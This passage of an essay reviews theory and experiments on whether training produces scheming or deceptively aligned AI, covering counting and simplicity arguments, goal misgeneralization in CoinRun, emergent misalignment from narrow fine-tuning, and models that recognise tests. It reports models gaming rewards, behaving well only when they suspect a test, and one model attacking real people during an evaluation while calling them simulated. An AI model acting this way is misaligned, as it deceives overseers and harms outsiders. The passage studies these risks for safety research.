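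A preference for models that use little computation counts against deception, since a deceptive model has to work out on each task why it should cooperate. Hubinger doubts that this will help much. He points to a double descent curve for language models trained to translate, in which the smallest model able to fit the training data had the worst test loss. He infers that a preference for little computation generalizes badly, and that developers will move away from it. But the smallest model has the fewest parameters as well as the least computation, so the curve doesn't separate a preference for speed from a preference for one kind of simplicity.

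Hubinger concludes that deception is the likely outcome in both cases, but he does not know how strongly training favours it. If the bias is 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, a modest change such as combining several models might reverse the odds. If it is 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training completely.

### Carlsmith's estimates

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two versions of the counting argument. The strict version is that more of the possible models that earn high reward are schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer. He does not accept this inference, because it treats training as a uniform draw from all those models. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is weak evidence of where he ate. Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy counting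 argument, though he calls it unprincipled and informal. This version is that many different goals would lead a model to scheme, and nobody has a strong account of why training would avoid them all, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight.

Training might also easily overcome a lopsided count. If there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent at least halved the set of remaining candidates, 100 steps could make up the difference. Training a very large model may take more than a million. But this works only if training favours the non-schemer. More steps don't help when a schemer and a non-schemer get the same reward using the same resources.

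Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a schemer would save by having a simpler goal. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. That is at most a million parameters per concept, or a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer also has to represent honesty to fake it, so a simpler goal can only reduce the number of extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

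Whether this saving is small depends on why simplicity matters. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simplicity matters because simpler goals leave more parameters free for earning reward, and 50 parameters are negligible for that purpose. But he also considers that SGD might favour simple models even when simplicity doesn't increase reward. The Oxford group's formula sets an upper limit on a function's probability, and with a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves that limit. A 50-bit advantage could then make the simpler goal 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable. This doesn't estimate the actual odds, because the formula gives only an upper limit and nobody has tested it on goals. It does show that a difference taking up a tiny share of a model's capacity could still have a large effect on which model training selects.

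He has other doubts about the simplicity argument. If training selected strongly for simple goals, regardless of the path training took, we should expect schemers to have the simplest long-term goal available, which might be to maximize hydrogen even if hydrogen never came up in training. He finds this hard to believe. Reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect might also take extra parameters, which would offset the parameters saved by having a simpler goal.

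Scheming takes extra computation, which gradient descent can select against. Carlsmith thinks training may well favor a non-schemer even if it is substantially worse in other ways, and he calls this a key source of hope. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at roughly 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AI systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

### The same count for overfitting

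Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope parodied the strict argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize, but one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalize, and by the logic of the strict argument, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

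They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on 992 problems, which leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions that fit the training data perfectly. A function picked uniformly from these would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. Real networks generalize on this task, even though networks can also represent functions that fit the training data and don't generalize. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training set and fail on new examples.

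Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one lists the possibilities. Bertrand's paradox, for example, concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints uniformly, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre uniformly, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint uniformly within the circle.

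Belrose and Pope also reject a narrower version of the counting argument, which applies indifference only to an AI system's goals on the grounds that goals explain behaviour and not the reverse. They doubt that training will produce a separate "goal slot" whose contents can vary while the rest of the network stays the same, because keeping a planner ready for every possible goal is less efficient than specializing. In their view, a network learns habits that depend on context, and a goal is a summary people give of the resulting behaviour.

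Belrose and Pope also argue that known inductive biases disfavour scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would handle long chains of if-then reasoning poorly. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must switch from cooperation to defection in response to a subtle cue. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

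### Counting algorithms instead of functions

Hubinger replied that the parody counts functions when it should count the algorithms a model could implement, many of which compute the same function. Among programs exactly 1,000 bits long, if 100 bits are enough to specify a straight line, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 programs compute the line. If memorizing the data points takes 600 bits, only 2^400 programs do that, even if the spare bits produce different behaviour everywhere else. Programs that compute the line therefore outnumber those that memorize the points by 2^500 to 1. Simple functions dominate this count, so it predicts that networks generalize. The same reasoning explains the simplicity bias of the parameter-function map.

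It is less clear that Hubinger counted this way in his talk. Rescaling a network's parameters can leave its function unchanged, so infinitely many settings produce any single internally aligned function, and "essentially only one" is not a count of settings. Hubinger replied that he was presenting the argument at a high level. Belrose objected that a network has a fixed structure and size, so results about programs of varying length don't apply to it. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the real parameter space of neural networks, but nobody understands it well enough yet. Pakman and colleagues' measurements of small digit classifiers are a count of that kind. Doing the same for goals would require a way to tell a network's goal from its parameters.

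Counting algorithms adds nothing to the simplicity argument. Steven Byrnes made this point in a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, explaining that a simpler specification leaves more bits free, so more models satisfy it. He added that the argument assumes a system already capable of long-term deceptive planning. He agreed that counting provides negligible evidence of danger if scheming is not a realistic option for a model.

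Carlsmith's reply concerned the hazy argument. He thought it would have been reasonable to take the possibility of overfitting seriously before anyone had trained a deep network, and that being wrong in that case doesn't discredit such reasoning in every other case. Similarly, if Bob played golf last week in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, that tells us little about which restaurant he chose. To infer that networks don't scheme from the fact that they don't overfit, one has to name a property that SGD selects for and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it might favour schemers. A bias towards models that behave alike in training and testing doesn't obviously exclude schemers either, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

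The parody refutes the strict counting argument. The number of functions or goals compatible with the training data doesn't determine what training will produce without a weighting, and the uniform weighting over functions is badly wrong. But the parody doesn't refute Hubinger's argument about routes, which doesn't rest on a count, and it doesn't establish which model is simpler. The success of networks on new addition problems also can't show that scheming is rare, because a schemer would solve those problems too. An estimate of 0.1% has to rest on Belrose and Pope's claims about known biases, which they present only briefly. A preference for smooth functions makes abrupt changes harder to learn but not impossible, as the random-label experiments show.

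### What training rewards and what it leaves open

Hubinger's set-up assumes that a sincerely aligned model can match a deceptive one in training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris drop this assumption in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). In their model, any internal computation that influences a network's actions gains influence if those actions lead training to reinforce it. They define a motivation's fitness as how much influence it gains over the deployed system through the behaviour it causes.

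A coding agent might be rewarded for the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Several motivations could earn the maximum reward. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something that deployment would make possible, such as long-term power, and tries to score well so that it will be deployed. A patchwork of narrower motivations, perhaps one for each kind of reward in training, could do equally well. The motivation the developers intended often earns less than the maximum. If some of the tests are faulty, code written to pass them anyway earns more than code that does what the developers asked. The training data then distinguish the sincerely aligned model from the others, and they favor the others.

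"Implicit priors" decide among equally fit motivations. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term for everything apart from selection on behaviour. Simplicity may favour reward-seeking and scheming over a patchwork of motivations, because one general motivation covers every task. Counting arguments favour scheming over reward-seeking, while speed favours reward-seeking over scheming and a patchwork over both. Disuse may also turn a schemer into a reward-seeker, because the circuits for its further goal may degrade if it only ever pursues reward in training. Mallen and Shlegeris put no numbers on these priors, so their model organizes the dispute but does not resolve it.

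One reason to think the priors matter a great deal is that many current models finish training without learning to exploit flaws in the reward. Doing so would have earned them more reward, but they didn't learn it because they never tried it. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining, which we could not have predicted by considering only which behaviour earns the most reward.

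Developers also test models and retrain those that fail, and this affects which motivations survive. For example, they can credibly offer a model high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motivation, but a schemer that wants to be deployed would refuse. Testing can therefore remove reward-seekers but leave competent schemers, unless the schemers mistake a test for a real opportunity and act on it.

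Path dependence remains a difficulty for Mallen and Shlegeris's model. If training penalizes an AI early on for exploiting one flaw, the AI may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. They accept that their model would be of little use if training mostly works like this.

In May 2026 Mallen identified a larger omission from the model, the effect of an AI system's own reflection and deliberation, which he thinks might be the main cause of its motivations. He also expects motivations to change during deployment, especially as systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another. If he is right, even a complete theory of inductive bias would predict only the motivations a system has when training ends.

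## What experiments show about unintended generalization, and whether theory is needed to predict it

The arguments about deceptive alignment are unresolved because nobody knows how training's inductive bias affects a system's goals. Researchers can still train a system, change its environment, and see what it pursues. They are looking for goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent under distribution shift but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

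### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

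The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the agent had learned to pursue instead. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, even though both were trained on the same levels with the same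 reward.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent go after coins anywhere.

Neither fix required a theory of generalization, and neither was guaranteed to work. A network could have learned to run right except in levels that resembled the unusual 2%. There are vastly more rules like this than ways of seeking the coin, so a strict counting argument would predict one of them, but training produced the intended rule.

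A little variation in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In a third experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are simpler or that give more frequent feedback, but this expectation doesn't predict how much variation a given task needs, so they had to find that out by experiment.

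Varying the data also requires someone to notice which features coincide. This is obvious in a game with one coin, but often not in the text that developers use to train language models.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley's team found the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Others have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and even unpopular taste in music.

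Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task becomes broadly misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) take this failure as a sign that researchers poorly understand the inductive biases of language models. They investigate why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes generally malicious rather than just a bad doctor.

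The first step was to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, which proved difficult. Adding good advice from other domains did not prevent the bad behaviour from spreading. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and with less than that it learned neither the bad medical advice nor the broad misalignment well. Penalising any change in the model's word probabilities for similar questions outside medicine did work.

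| Fine-tuning data | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice elsewhere | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

So the model can represent a narrow solution. The team compared it with the general solution in three versions of the experiment. One added a fixed vector to the model's internal calculations, and the other two added small sets of new weights.

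To measure efficiency, they scaled each learned adjustment up or down and recorded the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss in every version, and typically did so with a smaller adjustment. To measure stability, they replaced each adjustment x with

√(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as ε increased. If y is as long as x, this formula rotates the adjustment without lengthening it, so the amount of noise always matches the size of the parameters. That avoids the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues found in simple measures of curvature. Finally, the team removed the penalty and kept training. The narrow models went back to being broadly misaligned.

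Oddly, a generally malicious model fits bad medical advice better than a model trained to give only that. One member of the team suggested an explanation, which the experiments did not test. The narrow model needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and rare failures of that check add a lot to the loss. The loss on a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the general solution always gives the harmful word a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.22. The narrow solution gives it 0.9 on 95% of the examples, but on the other 5% the check fails and the probability is only 0.01. Its average loss is 0.33, although it does better on nearly every example. But language models recognize medical questions easily, so it isn't clear why the check would fail even that often.

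Fine-tuning does seem to favour the general solution strongly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how the learning rate changed during fine-tuning on risky financial advice, hoping to reach a solution that fitted the data equally well but was better aligned. They found no clear example of one. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

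It is less certain how long the effect lasts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in response length explained much of why a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once. After matching the lengths while preserving the content, the experimenters could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment.

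### Predicting the spread before fine-tuning

Li and colleagues think emergent misalignment looks mysterious only because researchers haven't asked how close the test questions are to the training data. They studied 12 combinations of six language models and four datasets. Their test set was 822 prompts from real users that a model could plausibly answer harmfully.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers ran each prompt through the original model and recorded its activations, the numbers the model computes internally. They measured the angle between these and the average activations for the fine-tuning prompts to see how far apart they were. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the fine-tuned model's answer to each prompt for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

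Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 by rank (Spearman) and −0.72 on the raw values (Pearson). Before fine-tuning, the same models had correlations of −0.07 and −0.10, so the prompts near the training data were not simply ones that already drew harmful answers.

These correlations somewhat overstate how well the method predicts. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported only the best-performing layer for each combination, though many other layers also showed the pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and explained between 20% and 50% of the variation.

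Adding a random token to the end of a question, or paraphrasing it, can change how harmful the answer is, and the distance hardly predicts this change either. Li and colleagues found a direction in activation space that predicts it better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. But they fitted that direction to the fine-tuned model's answers, so a developer could not use it before fine-tuning.

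Their other experiments count against the idea that fine-tuning switches on one general "evil" setting. When they rewrote advice data as code, or code data as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in similar formats. In the model Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

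The general solution therefore extends well beyond medicine, but not uniformly. This is a concern for anyone hoping to detect misalignment by monitoring a single direction.

The distance measure probably would not have prevented the surveyed experts' mistake. It ranks prompts by how badly a model will answer them, assuming the fine-tuning produces broad misalignment at all. The experts were wrong about whether insecure code would make a model malicious, which a distance between activations doesn't show.

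Neither team derived its result from a general theory of generalization. The older work on simplicity and flat minima helped Soligo and colleagues decide to measure parameter size and resistance to noise, but they had to train both solutions before they could compare them. Li and colleagues needed only the original model and the data, and their measure is an empirical regularity that no theorem supports.

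### The case for a theory

Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, thinks regularities like these won't be enough. Its researchers and their co-authors make the case in a position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025). They start by observing that most alignment methods work by choosing data. Developers fine-tune on examples of good answers, or on people's preferences between answers, and rely on training to turn these into a disposition. The data shape the model's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in new situations. Developers control only the data and can't see what structure will result.

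In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus gave a reason for concentrating on data. The same architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry, more specifically, that the free-energy trade-off can lead a Bayesian learner to a simpler solution than the aligned one, even when the training data specify aligned behaviour perfectly, so that the aligned solution has the lowest loss. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule that ignores some of them could be much simpler and still fit most of the data. As evidence that ordinary training can behave similarly, they cite an experiment in which small transformers, the type of network behind language models, first approached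 a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one. The simpler solution was the one that generalized, so the experiment shows that training can reach simpler solutions first but doesn't show that this leads to harmful generalization.

In Soligo and colleagues' experiments on emergent misalignment, the general solution was simpler, in that it needed a smaller adjustment, and it also had the lower loss. The learner had no trade-off to make between the two, so emergent misalignment is not a case of this mechanism. More data of the same kind would not help, because the malicious solution is the more accurate one here. The remedy is different data, such as the examples from other domains that the team used with its penalty.

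Joar Skalse, who doubts that the learning coefficient tracks simplicity, would rather study the parameter-function map directly. His best reason is that safety depends on which function a network computes, and the map at least concerns functions. But the usual version of the map describes networks with random parameters, whereas fine-tuning starts from parameters that already encode a great deal about medicine, malice and the other subjects in the pretraining text. To apply the map to fine-tuning, one would need to know how much of the space near those parameters each solution occupies. The noise test is a crude local measurement of this kind.

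Evan Hubinger's reply to the counting parody showed that he thinks nobody yet understands the parameter space of real networks well enough to predict generalization from theory. If he is right, researchers have to rely mostly on experiments for now.

It is also unclear whether we can learn anything about a trait like scheming from the biases that theorists study. Description length and flatness are properties of functions and parameters, while scheming concerns a model's reasons for behaving well. Connecting them takes guesses like Carlsmith's estimate that a schemer might save 50 parameters. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, avoids much of this difficulty by focusing on which of several policies with similar loss a language model tends to learn by default. Experiments can address that question without first estimating each policy's description length.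 The agenda's case for the work is that developers can never train a model on every situation it will meet, and that reward hacking and scheming are hard to remove by selecting on behaviour.

Defenders of the experimental approach can point out that machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no theory of this kind. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of the steam engine, which engineers improved by tinkering until higher pressures made accidents deadly. Hoogland describes an 1817 boiler explosion at Norwich that killed ten people, after which a committee of Parliament recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before thermodynamics. The example supports Timaeus's claim that theory eventually mattered, but it also shows that people can make a dangerous machine safer before they understand it, by testing it, which worked here partly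 because a boiler behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

### Models that recognize tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models have also become better at recognizing when someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) attributes this to their growing general capabilities and gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as a prime example.

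A model that can tell tests from real use poses a serious problem for anyone who wants to settle questions about scheming by experiment. For such a model, the move from tests to real use is a distribution shift, and good behaviour in tests is consistent both with always behaving well and with behaving well only when it suspects a test. The signs of a test correspond to the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues could separate the coin from that end by moving it, but an evaluator would have to build tests that a very capable model can't distinguish from real use, which gets harder as models get better at recognizing tests.

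Still, a model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. cheema discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure how often models do. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts of its behaviour, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Suspecting a test might make a model behave better or worse.

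During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

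I would extend their advice only in one direction.

When a model detects signs that it is being tested, good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, though bad behaviour still counts against it.

Measuring a model's parameters and internal states might help here, because these measurements don't rely only on the model's behavior. Hoogland says a main purpose of interpretability research is to tell a deceptive model from an aligned one when both behave identically in training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose developing a mathematical foundation for such measurements in future work, but they concede that the level of understanding that safety requires may be out of reach.
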